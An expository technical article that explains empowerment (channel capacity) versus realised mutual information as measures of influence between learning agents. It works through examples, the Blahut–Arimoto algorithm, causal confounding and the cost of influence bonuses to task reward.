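# Empowerment and Mutual Information: Potential and Actual Influence Between Learning Agents

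## Actual and potential influence: the two measures and the terms they need

When two agents share an environment, one agent's action can change what the other does next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn through trial and reward, measure this effect with information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. They treat one agent's action as the signal sent and whatever follows it (a new state of the environment, or the other agent's next action) as the signal received. Mutual information is the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what follows, given how the agent currently behaves. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information the agent could achieve by changing how it chooses its actions.

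An agent's actual and potential influence can differ greatly. An agent that always takes the same action transmits no information through it, even if its partner would react at once to any other. This difference matters in practice because some designers reward learning agents for influence. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes a bonus whose expected value is the mutual information between two agents' actions. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) reward potential influence instead, arguing that a bonus for actual influence can interfere with a good strategy once the agents have found it.

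The names for the two measures vary. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, contrasts potential with actual information flow. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use the terms potential and effective empowerment and note that people sometimes conflate the two. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the actual quantity "on-policy empowerment". Whatever the terms, the distinction is between realised mutual information, which depends on how the agent acts, and a capacity that is independent of the agent's behaviour.

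### Policy, support and channel

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. The *support* of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability:

supp π(· | s) = { a : π(a | s) > 0 }.

A narrow-support policy puts all or nearly all its probability on one or a few actions. Agents often end up with such policies when they have learned a task well and one action is best.

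A *channel* is the table of probabilities p(b | a, s) of each outcome b given each action a in state s. It covers every action the agent could take but does not specify how often the agent takes each one.

A small game illustrates all the definitions. A sender chooses left or right (action A), and a partner watches and copies the choice on the next step (action B). In the channel p(B | A), p(left | left) and p(right | right) are 1, and the other two entries are 0.

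### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(A) = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over all actions. Logarithms to base 2 give bits; natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A sender that goes left and right equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90% left and 10% right the entropy is 0.469 bits, and a sender that always goes left has none.

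Seeing the partner's action may reduce the uncertainty about the sender's. *Conditional entropy*, H(A | B), is the uncertainty about A that remains on average once one knows B. *Mutual information* is the size of the reduction, and it comes out the same in both directions:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, also writes it out as an average over actions, which makes it easier to see where the bits come from:

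I(A; B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | a) log₂ [ p(b | a) / p(b) ].

For each action, the inner sum compares the outcomes that follow that action with the outcomes that occur overall. The outer sum weights each comparison by how often the agent takes the action.

In the copying game, the partner's move reveals the sender's move exactly, so H(A | B) is 0 and the mutual information equals the sender's entropy. This is 1 bit when the sender goes left and right equally often, 0.469 bits when it goes left 90% of the time, and 0 when it always makes the same move. The weighted form shows why the value falls. In the 90% case, each move to the right transmits 3.32 bits and each move to the left transmits 0.15 bits, but the sender goes right only one time in ten, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.469 bits. If the sender never goes right, that term drops out of the sum, even though the partner would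 still copy a move to the right exactly.

*Conditional mutual information* is the average, over states, of the information that actions carry within each state:

I(A; B | S) = Σ p(s) I(A; B | S = s).

Conditioning on the state can change the result completely. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action reveals which room it is in, but within either room the action gives almost no information about the next state. If the copying partner is in both rooms and the sender spends half its time in each, the sender goes left half the time overall, and I(A; B) is 1 bit. Within each room the sender's action never varies, so I(A; B | S) is 0. A policy can therefore look varied across a whole record of play and still be deterministic in every state.

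### Channel capacity

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions could achieve while the channel stays as it is:

C = max over ω of I(A; B), with A drawn from ω.

van der Heiden and colleagues call ω the *hypothetical policy*. It serves to compute the capacity, and the agent need not act on it. With an exact copier, mutual information equals the entropy of the sender's action, and the entropy of a two-way choice peaks at 50/50, so the capacity is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit for a sender that has never once gone right, because the maximisation puts ω in the place of that sender's own policy.

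Imperfect copying lowers both figures. Capdepuy calculates that a binary channel that inverts its input one time in four has a capacity of about 0.19 bits. The table compares a partner that miscopies at this rate with the exact copier.

| Sender's policy (left/right) | Sender's entropy (bits) | Realised information, exact copier (bits) | Realised information, copier wrong one time in four (bits) |
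|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0.189 |
| 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.070 |
| 99/1 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity, whatever the policy | | 1 | 0.189 |

Capdepuy notes that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same outcome, or when the outcome is random and unrelated to the action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when each action has one certain outcome, capacity reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach.

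For noisy channels of any size, researchers use an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from some distribution over actions and measures, for each action, how far its outcomes diverge from the average outcomes. It multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that divergence, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. Started at 90/10 with the exact copier, it arrives at 50/50 in a single step, because the exponentials are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 and cancel the starting probabilities. Started at 100/0 it never moves, since, as Salge and colleagues note, the algorithm cannot turn a zero probability into a positive one. An agent's own narrow policy is thus a bad starting point for working out what the agent could do. (A uniform distribution is a safe start but not always the end: it happens to reach capacity in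 the copying game, and in general it falls short.)

### Two ceilings

How high can each measure go? For realised information the limit follows directly from the definition. The conditional entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. From I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) it follows that the information is at most H(A), and from I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A) that it is at most H(B). Hence

I(A; B) ≤ min { H(A), H(B) }.

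The mutual information between two agents' actions cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's actions. Van der Heiden and colleagues base their objection to rewarding realised information on this bound, because both agents must keep varying their actions to keep the reward high, whether or not the task requires it.

The limit on capacity takes one more step. A variable with n possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ n. The gap between the two is

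log₂ n − H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ [ p(a) / (1/n) ],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution p and the uniform one, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Write |A| for the number of actions open to the sender and |B| for the number open to the partner. Whatever ω one tries, the information is at most the smaller of the two entropies, and these are at most log₂ |A| and log₂ |B|. The best ω is no exception, so

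C ≤ log₂ min { |A|, |B| }.

In the copying game this limit is 1 bit, and the exact copier reaches it. Giving the sender ten more actions would not raise it while the partner still had two. Over a window of T steps, the sender's side of the limit becomes T log₂ |A|. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states it in this form. Realised information also can never exceed capacity, because the agent's own policy is one of the candidates for ω.

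As a policy narrows, the entropy of its actions falls towards zero, and so does the upper bound on realised information. The upper bound on capacity does not change, because it depends only on how many actions exist. Capacity can be high even when the receiver's behaviour is narrow, but only if the receiver would act differently if the sender did. Suppose the sender goes left 99 times in a hundred. A receiver that copies the sender also goes left 99 times in a hundred, and the capacity is still 1 bit. A receiver that goes left 99 times in a hundred without looking at the sender has the same action entropy, but the capacity is 0.

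### What an agent could do in principle

Empowerment was at first an idea about single organisms and robots. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a utility function that would suit any agent without a designer tuning it for each task. They had noticed that people pursue money, chimpanzees pursue rank, and Othello players tend to do better with more available moves, and that in each case the favoured position leaves many options open. They defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the reading of the agent's own sensor after the last of them. It measures "how much the agent could do in principle", which they note generally differs from the change the agent actually makes. An agent with a hundred actions but only one perceivable result has zero empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either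 of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit.

In their grid-world calculations, an agent on an open grid can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is the logarithm of that number, or 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. They then add a box that the agent can perceive. If the box is immovable, it blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, it can also control the box's final position, and empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits. Each value is calculated for a cell of the grid, so an agent standing beside the pushable box has the same empowerment whether or not it ever pushes the box.

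The definition secures this by removing the link through which an agent's sensors ordinarily help determine its actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv leave that link out of the causal diagram in *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, so that the agent counts as free to choose any sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent driven by empowerment works out how it could affect the world but does not carry this out. The maximising distribution therefore does not describe how the agent behaves, although both 2005 papers say that the agent should follow it to inject the most information into its sensor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this distribution a device for scoring the state.

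*The Geometry of Empowerment* illustrates the difference with two hikers. One climbs to a summit and stays there, with every trail open, which corresponds to seeking a state of high capacity. The other starts from the summit and goes down a different trail each time, which corresponds to realising information. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that potential empowerment measures how good a state is, and effective empowerment measures how good a set of policies is from that state. Belikov points out that an agent therefore cannot optimise the empowerment of a given state by acting well in it. A policy can only take the agent to states with higher capacity. The alternative, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv study in the companion paper, is to change the agent's sensors and actuators.

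With the state written in, the definition reads

E(s) = max over ω of I(A; B | S = s).

Suppose the partner copies the sender when it can see the sender, and moves at random when a wall stands between them. The sender's empowerment over the partner's action is then 1 bit in the open and 0 bits behind the wall. The sender's policy matters here only because it determines how much time the sender spends on each side of the wall.

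Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its state. Suppose the partner copies in one room and does the opposite in another, and the sender cannot tell the rooms apart. Averaged over both rooms, each action is followed by left and right equally often, so the capacity for this sender is 0, although it is 1 bit in each room alone. Salge and colleagues state that, in general, knowing the context can raise average empowerment and never lowers it. A learning agent also has to work from an estimate of the channel. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the capacity of the true channel "objective empowerment" and the capacity of the channel that the agent believes in "subjective empowerment".

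### When the receiver is a learning agent

The laws of the grid world fix what happens to a box that someone pushes. What a partner does depends on the partner's policy, and so that policy becomes part of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, whose setting is a person with a robot assistant, write this out explicitly. If the person takes action a while the robot takes action r with probability π(r | s), the channel from the person's action to the next state s′ is

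p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(r | s) P(s′ | s, a, r),

where P is the environment's own rule for what follows from both actions together and the sum runs over the robot's actions. Change π and the channel changes, with the physics and the person's abilities untouched.

*Transfer empowerment*, the measure that van der Heiden and colleagues use, ends the channel at the receiver's next action, so the sender's influence has to pass through the receiver's sensor and then its policy. An earlier version, by Salge and Polani, ends the channel at the receiver's sensor reading. If the receiver sees the sender's move clearly but disregards it, the channel to the sensor has a capacity of 1 bit and the channel to the action has a capacity of zero.

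The second part of the route contributes the *response rule*, which is how the receiver would act after each possible action of the sender, including actions the sender never takes. Training can change this rule. Suppose a sender always goes left and its partner is rewarded for matching it. At first the partner copies exactly, and the capacity is 1 bit. But the partner would earn the same reward by always going left, so its response to a move to the right can drift. If it comes to follow such a move only half the time and otherwise goes left, the capacity is 0.322 bits. If it stops following altogether, the capacity is 0. In actual play both agents go left throughout, so the realised information is always 0. Van der Heiden and colleagues describe this failure in agents that overfit to their training partners and act on the move they expect instead of reacting to the move itself.

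Computing a capacity also holds the receiver fixed, so the result measures how much ω would transmit to the partner as it is now. If the sender actually used ω for a long time, a learning partner would adapt to it, which would change the channel for which ω was the best choice. Empowerment over a learning agent therefore describes one moment in its training.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe the same dependence from the receiver's side. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and they prove that when two agents, Alice and Bob, observe only each other's actions, Alice's empowerment equals Bob's plasticity. An agent that always produces the same output has zero plasticity, so any agent facing it has zero empowerment, however capable that agent is.

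### Correlation and influence

Mutual information is symmetric, so the sender's action carries as much information about the partner's action as the partner's does about the sender's. We therefore cannot tell from its value alone which agent affected the other, or whether either did. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) observes that one can interpret the information between a channel's input and output causally in Shannon's setting, but that confounding makes this harder in general networks of causes.

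Confounding means that a third variable drives both of the others. Suppose a light shows left or right with equal probability, and the sender follows it nine times in ten. One partner always follows the light and ignores the sender, while another copies the sender exactly. I(A; B) is 0.531 bits with the light-following partner, even though the sender has no influence on it, and 1 bit with the copier. Conditioning on the light removes the confounding. Once the light is known, the sender's action still varies, because it matches the light only 90% of the time. The light-following partner's action reflects none of that variation and the copier's reflects all of it, so I(A; B | light) is 0 bits for the light-follower and 0.469 bits for the copier.

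The cleaner remedy is to intervene. An experimenter sets the sender's action by force, whatever the light shows, and records what the partner does. Judea Pearl's notation for the resulting probabilities is p(b | do(a)), to distinguish them from the p(b | a) that a passive observer would estimate. Ay and Polani built a measure of *information flow* on them, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives in the form

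I(A → B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | do(a)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′)) ].

Take out every "do" and ordinary mutual information is left. Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum of the same kind of flow over all the ways of setting the action, so the channel in the definition is the interventional one. Observed frequencies can stand in for it only if one can rule out common causes and any effect running back from the outcome to the action. (Where actions and outcomes alternate over many steps such feedback is normal, and directed information, which counts only influence running forward in time, takes the place of mutual information.)

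When nobody can intervene, a correction is sometimes possible. If the light is the only common cause, then

p(b | do(a)) = Σ p(b | a, l) p(l),

where l stands for what the light shows. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) attaches a condition to this back-door adjustment, as causal theorists call it: the data must contain all the relevant combinations. A sender that obeyed the light every time would never go right while the light showed left. The copier and the light-follower would then produce identical records, with 1 bit of mutual information before conditioning on the light and none after, and no calculation from those records could tell them apart.

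Influence is easier to measure between simulated agents because the researcher has their policies. If the sender draws its action at random from π(a | s), and S includes everything the draw depends on, then the action is independent of all other causes of the outcome given S, and I(A; B | S) measures influence. Agents with memory also act on past observations, so S must include those too. If two agents remember the same earlier event but the analysis conditions only on the present scene, that event is an uncontrolled common cause, like the light.

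## A hundred actions of which one matters: how the assumed action distribution changes the measure

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, which the channel does not specify. If the agent has a settled policy, one can use the frequencies from that policy. But designers often want to rate the situations an agent might get into before it has learned anything, when it has no policy to use. The simplest substitute is to treat all actions as equally likely. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives two small examples in which the mutual information calculated this way is far below the channel's capacity.

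In the first example an agent has 100 actions. It starts in a state where all of them have the same effect, so mutual information and capacity are both 0. It then enters a state where actions a₁ to a₉₉ lead to state 1 and a₁₀₀ leads to state 2. Each action has one certain outcome, so the information equals the entropy of the outcome. With uniform actions this is

I = − 0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats,

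which Jung and colleagues give as about 0.05. Capacity is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the agent would reach it by taking a₁₀₀ half the time. The agent has gained a real choice between two results, and the uniform value has hardly moved from 0.

The agent's actions have the highest possible entropy, ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The mutual information is still low because it cannot exceed min { H(A), H(B) }, and H(B) is small when nearly all the actions have the same result. Adding redundant actions lowers the mutual information further. With uniform actions, it is 0.325 nats when one action in ten is distinctive and 0.008 nats when one in a thousand is. Capacity is 0.693 nats in every case.

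Something similar happens in the taxi domain, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger and delivers them. The taxi has four moves, a pick-up action and a drop-off action, and the last two do nothing in most places. Jung and colleagues computed empowerment over three steps and found that it ranges from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, which corresponds to 5 to 16 distinguishable results from 216 possible action sequences. Empowerment rises within two steps of a waiting passenger, and within two steps of the destination once the passenger is in the car, because the taxi can then arrive in time for a pick-up or drop-off to have an effect within the three steps.

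### Absorbing states

The second example has three states and two actions, A and D. State 3 is absorbing, so an agent that enters it never leaves. The two actions have different outcomes in state 2 and overlapping outcomes in state 1. Jung and colleagues compared uniform and capacity-achieving distributions over sequences of one to five actions. They report e raised to the power of the information in nats, which is an effective number of options. A value of 1 means no influence, and 2 means as much influence as two actions with distinct results.

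| State | Distribution over sequences | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 1 | Capacity-achieving | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| 2 | Uniform | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| 2 | Capacity-achieving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for state 2 are consistent with one action keeping the agent there and the other sending it to state 3, where it stays whatever it does next. Five steps give 2⁵ = 32 action sequences. Only the sequence that repeats the first action every time ends in state 2, and the other 31 end in state 3. This is the hundred-action problem with 32 actions. Uniform choice gives 0.139 nats, or 1.149 effective options. Jung and colleagues seem to have cut the decimals instead of rounding. Each further step doubles the number of sequences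 and halves the share that avoids state 3, so the number of effective options under uniform choice keeps falling towards 1.

The capacity-achieving distribution puts half its probability on the one sequence that stays in state 2. Jung and colleagues explain that the maximisation gives zero probability to actions with the same outcome. Doing this is sufficient to achieve capacity but not necessary, because any division of the other half among the remaining 31 sequences gives the same information.

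In this small world the two distributions rank the three states in the same order at every horizon, although uniform actions make state 2 look almost as bad as the state with no options. In other worlds the order can change. Suppose the agent with 100 actions could instead go to a state where fifty actions aim at one outcome and fifty at another, but the opposite outcome occurs one time in four. Uniform actions and the best distribution both give 0.131 nats there. A designer who assumed uniform actions would rate this unreliable state above the one with a₁₀₀ (0.131 against 0.056 nats), even though the agent can choose between two results with certainty in the state with a₁₀₀.

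### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm by hand

For a channel with N actions, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give every action the probability p(a) = 1/N.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur: q(b) = Σ p(a) p(b | a).
3. For each action, measure how far its outcomes diverge from that average: d(a) = Σ p(b | a) ln [ p(b | a) / q(b) ].
4. Multiply each p(a) by e to the power d(a), then divide all the results by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
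5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate Σ p(a) d(a) changes by less than a chosen threshold.

Actions whose results are rare have a large d(a), so the algorithm makes them more likely. Their results then become less rare, and d(a) falls.

On the hundred-action channel, q starts at 0.99 for state 1 and 0.01 for state 2. Each of the first 99 actions has d = ln(1/0.99) = 0.010, and a₁₀₀ has d = ln 100 = 4.605. The first estimate is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats, the mutual information under uniform actions. Step 4 multiplies the probability of each of the first 99 actions by 1/0.99, bringing their total to 1, and the probability of a₁₀₀ by 100, bringing it to 1 as well. Dividing by the sum, 2, gives a₁₀₀ a probability of 1/2 and each of the 99 redundant actions 1/198. In the second iteration both outcomes are equally likely, so every action has d = ln 2 and the estimate is 0.693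 nats. The update now multiplies every probability by the same number, so the distribution stays the same after normalization and the algorithm stops.

It takes longer when there is noise. Suppose a₁₀₀ leads to state 2 only half the time and otherwise to state 1. The capacity is then ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats. (This is the same as for a partner that follows a move to the right only half the time.)

| Updates | Probability of a₁₀₀ | Information (nats) | Largest d(a) (nats) |
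|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 1.959 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 1.026 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.202 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.394 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The last column shows how much further the estimate could rise. According to Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, a distribution is optimal when d(a) equals the capacity for every action in use and does not exceed it for any other. Until then, the capacity lies between the current information and the largest d(a). This range is 0.202 to 0.422 nats after three updates and only 0.006 nats wide after ten. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues required a gap of this kind to be no more than 10⁻⁸ nats in their simulations.

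### What the calculation costs

The number of updates is seldom a problem. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports that three or four were typically enough in a deterministic grid world, starting from uniform probabilities. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) typically needed about 50 when the agent was uncertain about its food supply. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of updates grows extremely slowly with the number of actions.

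The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of action sequences. An agent with |A| actions has N = |A|ⁿ sequences of n steps. When the outcomes form a finite table, one update takes work proportional to N times the number of outcomes. Jung and colleagues had continuous states, so they could not use such a table. They drew random outcomes for each sequence and calculated the probability of each outcome under every sequence, so the work grows with N². Six actions and three steps give 216 sequences and about 47,000 pairs of sequences, while five steps give 7,776 sequences and about 60 million pairs.

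The amount of computation required can affect how an agent behaves. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put an agent with five actions on a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. They computed empowerment over five steps, which required considering 3,125 sequences for every combination of position, energy and belief about the food. The agent found one food source and stayed near it, which they attribute partly to the short horizon. A ten-step horizon would have included the other source, but they ruled it out because 9.8 million sequences would take too much computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a faster approximation, "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the sequences that contribute most and joins them into longer ones. In large environments, researchers use learned estimates, such as the lower bound that Ji and colleagues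 train in *Scaling Empowered Agents*.

### Uniform, own-policy and capacity-achieving distributions

With a uniform distribution, the measure is how much the outcome would depend on the agent's action if the agent picked at random from its list, so the value depends on how someone drew up the list. If a designer deletes 98 of the 99 redundant actions, the uniform value rises from 0.056 to 0.693 nats. The agent can still bring about exactly the same results as before, and capacity does not change.

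Mutual information computed under the agent's own policy measures how much influence the agent is exercising now. On the hundred-action channel, an agent that takes a₁₀₀ one time in ten transmits 0.325 nats. An agent transmits nothing if it always takes a₁₀₀, or if it chooses evenly among the other 99 actions, even though its actions then have an entropy of 4.60 nats. Some objectives use the agent's own policy by design. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) contrasts empowerment with one of these, predictive information, for which the policy determines the agent's actions from what it senses.

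With the capacity-achieving distribution, one asks how much influence the agent could have if it acted in whatever way transmitted the most.

A maze from *Active Inference* shows how the three differ as an agent moves. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm of the maze, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other a shock, and the cue reveals which is which. Once the agent enters an arm it is stuck there, so its actions have no further effect. At the start, going left and going right are equivalent, because each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. After the cue, all three actions have different predictable results. The table gives the information in bits, and the uniform values follow from the same probabilities.

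| Situation | Uniform | Policy of an agent that always seeks the cheese by way of the cue | Capacity-achieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.918 | 0 | 1 |
| After the cue | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Stuck in an arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cheese-seeking agent never varies its action, so its realised information is 0 throughout and does not show that the cue improved its position or that the arm is a trap. Assuming uniform actions works well here because at most two of the three actions are redundant before the agent is stuck.

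An agent's policy can look much less narrow to someone who does not know its goal. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has eight actions and five possible goals, and always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal. For any one goal, the action is fixed and the realised information is 0. When the action distribution was averaged over the five equally likely goals, the realised information was 0.497 bits, against a mean capacity of 0.585. Across 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the two measures were highest in the same state in only 57.8% of cases. The differences were mostly small, since the state with the most realised information ranked on average at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity.

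### Options that the agent never uses

The capacity-achieving distribution gives a₁₀₀ as much weight as the other 99 actions together, but the agent may never find this action or never want it. An agent choosing at random has a 37% chance of missing a₁₀₀ in its first hundred tries, and an agent that knows about it may have no reason to go to state 2. *Active Inference* credits a similar example to Daniel Polani, one of the originators of empowerment. A footballer can kick the ball in many directions, but one who wants to score and faces an open goal will kick it in only one. The paper argues that one should ideally measure what an agent can actually do given its beliefs and preferences, but there is no working definition of this yet.

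*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) partly addresses this problem by calculating capacity only over the action sequences that fit within the agent's initial budget. The calculation still includes sequences that the agent has not discovered or does not want to use.

The usual reply is that capacity is meant to rate the situation and not to predict behaviour. Jung and colleagues mention a goalkeeper who is about to face a penalty and stands in the middle of the goal. The position is good because the keeper can dive either way from it, and it was no worse a position if the keeper then dives left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the difference between capacity and realised information the "capacity margin", and they say that a large margin is not a fault in the person's behaviour. (Whether an option should count when it serves no goal the person could have is a further question.)

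This is a good answer for options that the agent knows about and does not want, but it is less convincing for options the agent has not found. When Jung and colleagues let an agent learn the channel for itself, it estimated the effects of each action only from the occasions on which it had taken that action. An agent that had never tried a₁₀₀ would have no data about it, so its estimate of its own empowerment could miss the second outcome entirely. A designer with the full table can still correctly rate the state at 0.693 nats, but the agent cannot use that figure to decide where to go until it has tried the action or learned about it some other way.

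## A sender and a copying partner: when a reward for information costs task reward

Suppose the sender in the copying game also has a task: going left earns Δ more per step than going right, whatever the partner does. The partner still copies exactly. The sender should then always go left. A designer who wants the two agents to coordinate now adds a bonus of β times the realised information between their moves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines task reward and influence reward in a weighted sum of this kind. With the bonus in place, always going left is no longer the sender's best policy. (Variation would cost nothing if the better move depended on something that only the sender could see, but here left is always better.)

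### The best mix of two actions

Write p for the probability that the sender goes left. The realised information is again the sender's entropy, so the sender's average reward per step, counting from what a move to the right earns, is

J(p) = pΔ + β [ − p ln p − (1 − p) ln (1 − p) ].

Its slope is

dJ/dp = Δ − β ln [ p / (1 − p) ].

The second derivative, −β / [ p(1 − p) ], is negative everywhere, so J has a single maximum, at the point where the slope is zero:

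p / (1 − p) = exp(Δ/β).

The right-hand side is finite for every β above zero, so the best p is below 1 for any positive bonus. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5 per nat, the odds of going left are e² to 1, or 7.39 to 1, so p is 0.881. Per step, the sender gains a bonus of 0.183 for 0.365 nats of realised information and loses 0.119 of task reward. Its total reward is 1.064 per step, compared with 1 if it always went left.

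| β (per nat) | Best p | Realised information (nats) | Task reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.119 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

If a designer measures information in bits instead of nats but keeps β at 0.5, the same amount of information earns a larger reward, and the best p falls to 0.8.

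For a given β, the loss peaks at 0.278β per step, when Δ is 1.28β. At β = 0.5, that is a loss of 0.139 per step. The loss is lower for smaller Δ because the sender loses little each time it chooses right, and lower for larger Δ because it rarely chooses right.

*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) derives the best policy for tasks with many states and steps. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of the sum of three terms: the immediate reward divided by β, the discounted value of the next state divided by β, and the average logarithm of the probability with which an observer could infer the action from its outcome. With an exact copier, the observer can always infer the action, so the third term is zero. If both moves also lead to equally good futures, the odds between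 them reduce to exp(Δ/β). When the futures differ, the long-run difference in value replaces Δ, so the policy chooses an action that ruins the rest of the game much less often than one that only slightly lowers the immediate reward.

### Why deviating pays

With an exact copier, the influence reward for a move is the logarithm of one over its probability, so rarer moves earn more. At p = 0.99, a move to the right earns ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a move to the left earns 0.01 nats. Weighted by β = 0.5, these bonuses are 2.30 and 0.005. Going right instead of left lowers task reward by 1 and raises the bonus by about 2.3, so the sender gains about 1.3 each time it deviates.

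A learning algorithm that uses these totals will make right more frequent, which lowers the bonus for it. The process stops at p = 0.881, where the totals are equal, at 1 + 0.063 for left and 0 + 1.063 for right. If p rises above 0.881 again, right has the higher total. Learning therefore cannot stop the sender from sometimes choosing right while β is unchanged.

Belikov describes the case with no task, which corresponds to Δ = 0. Two agents take turns sending each other symbols and replying predictably. Both earn the full reward by choosing their symbols uniformly at random, even though the messages do nothing useful.

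### Partners that make mistakes

Many reinforcement-learning methods reward agents for the entropy of their actions to keep them exploring. When the partner copies the sender exactly, a bonus for realised information is identical to such an entropy bonus. The same holds whenever the outcome reveals the action with certainty, because H(A | B) is then zero. Leibfried and colleagues obtain entropy regularisation as a special case of their objective by replacing the observer's inference with a uniform guess, which makes the third term constant.

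With a noisy partner the two come apart. The partner that miscopies one time in four goes left with probability r = 0.25 + 0.5p, and the information is the entropy of its move minus a constant 0.562 nats of noise. As p approaches 1, the influence reward for going right approaches

0.75 ln (0.75/0.25) + 0.25 ln (0.25/0.75) = 0.549 nats.

With an exact copier, the marginal gain in information from going right grows without limit as p approaches 1. This partner goes right a quarter of the time even when the sender never does, so a move to the right never produces a wholly new response, and the gain stays finite. The bonus therefore pulls the sender away from p = 1 only if 0.549β is more than Δ, which for Δ = 1 means β has to exceed 1.82. At β = 0.5 the sender always goes left, as it would with no bonus, whereas an entropy bonus of the same weight would keep p at 0.881. At β = 2 the information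 bonus gives p = 0.962 and the entropy bonus gives 0.622.

The kind of noise also matters. The partner that follows every move to the left but only half of those to the right never goes right unless the sender has. The influence reward for a move to the right again grows without limit as those moves become rarer, so every positive β pulls the sender away from the best policy for the task. The effect is small, though, and at β = 0.5 the best p is 0.991. If the partner ignores the sender completely, the information bonus has no effect, while the entropy bonus still has its usual effect.

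This qualifies van der Heiden and colleagues' objection to rewarding realised information. They base it on the entropy ceiling, which shows that an agent with a narrow policy earns little bonus, but not that the agent will widen its policy to earn more. That depends on how much influence reward the next rare action would bring compared with the task reward lost by taking it. The more exactly a partner responds, the stronger the incentive to widen the policy, so the two rewards conflict most between agents that already coordinate well.

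### Replacing the bonus by empowerment

If the designer rewards capacity instead, the bonus is 0.693β whatever the sender's mix of actions. The average reward is then pΔ + 0.693β, which increases in p with slope Δ, so p = 1 is best. At β = 0.5 the sender receives 1.347 per step and loses no task reward.

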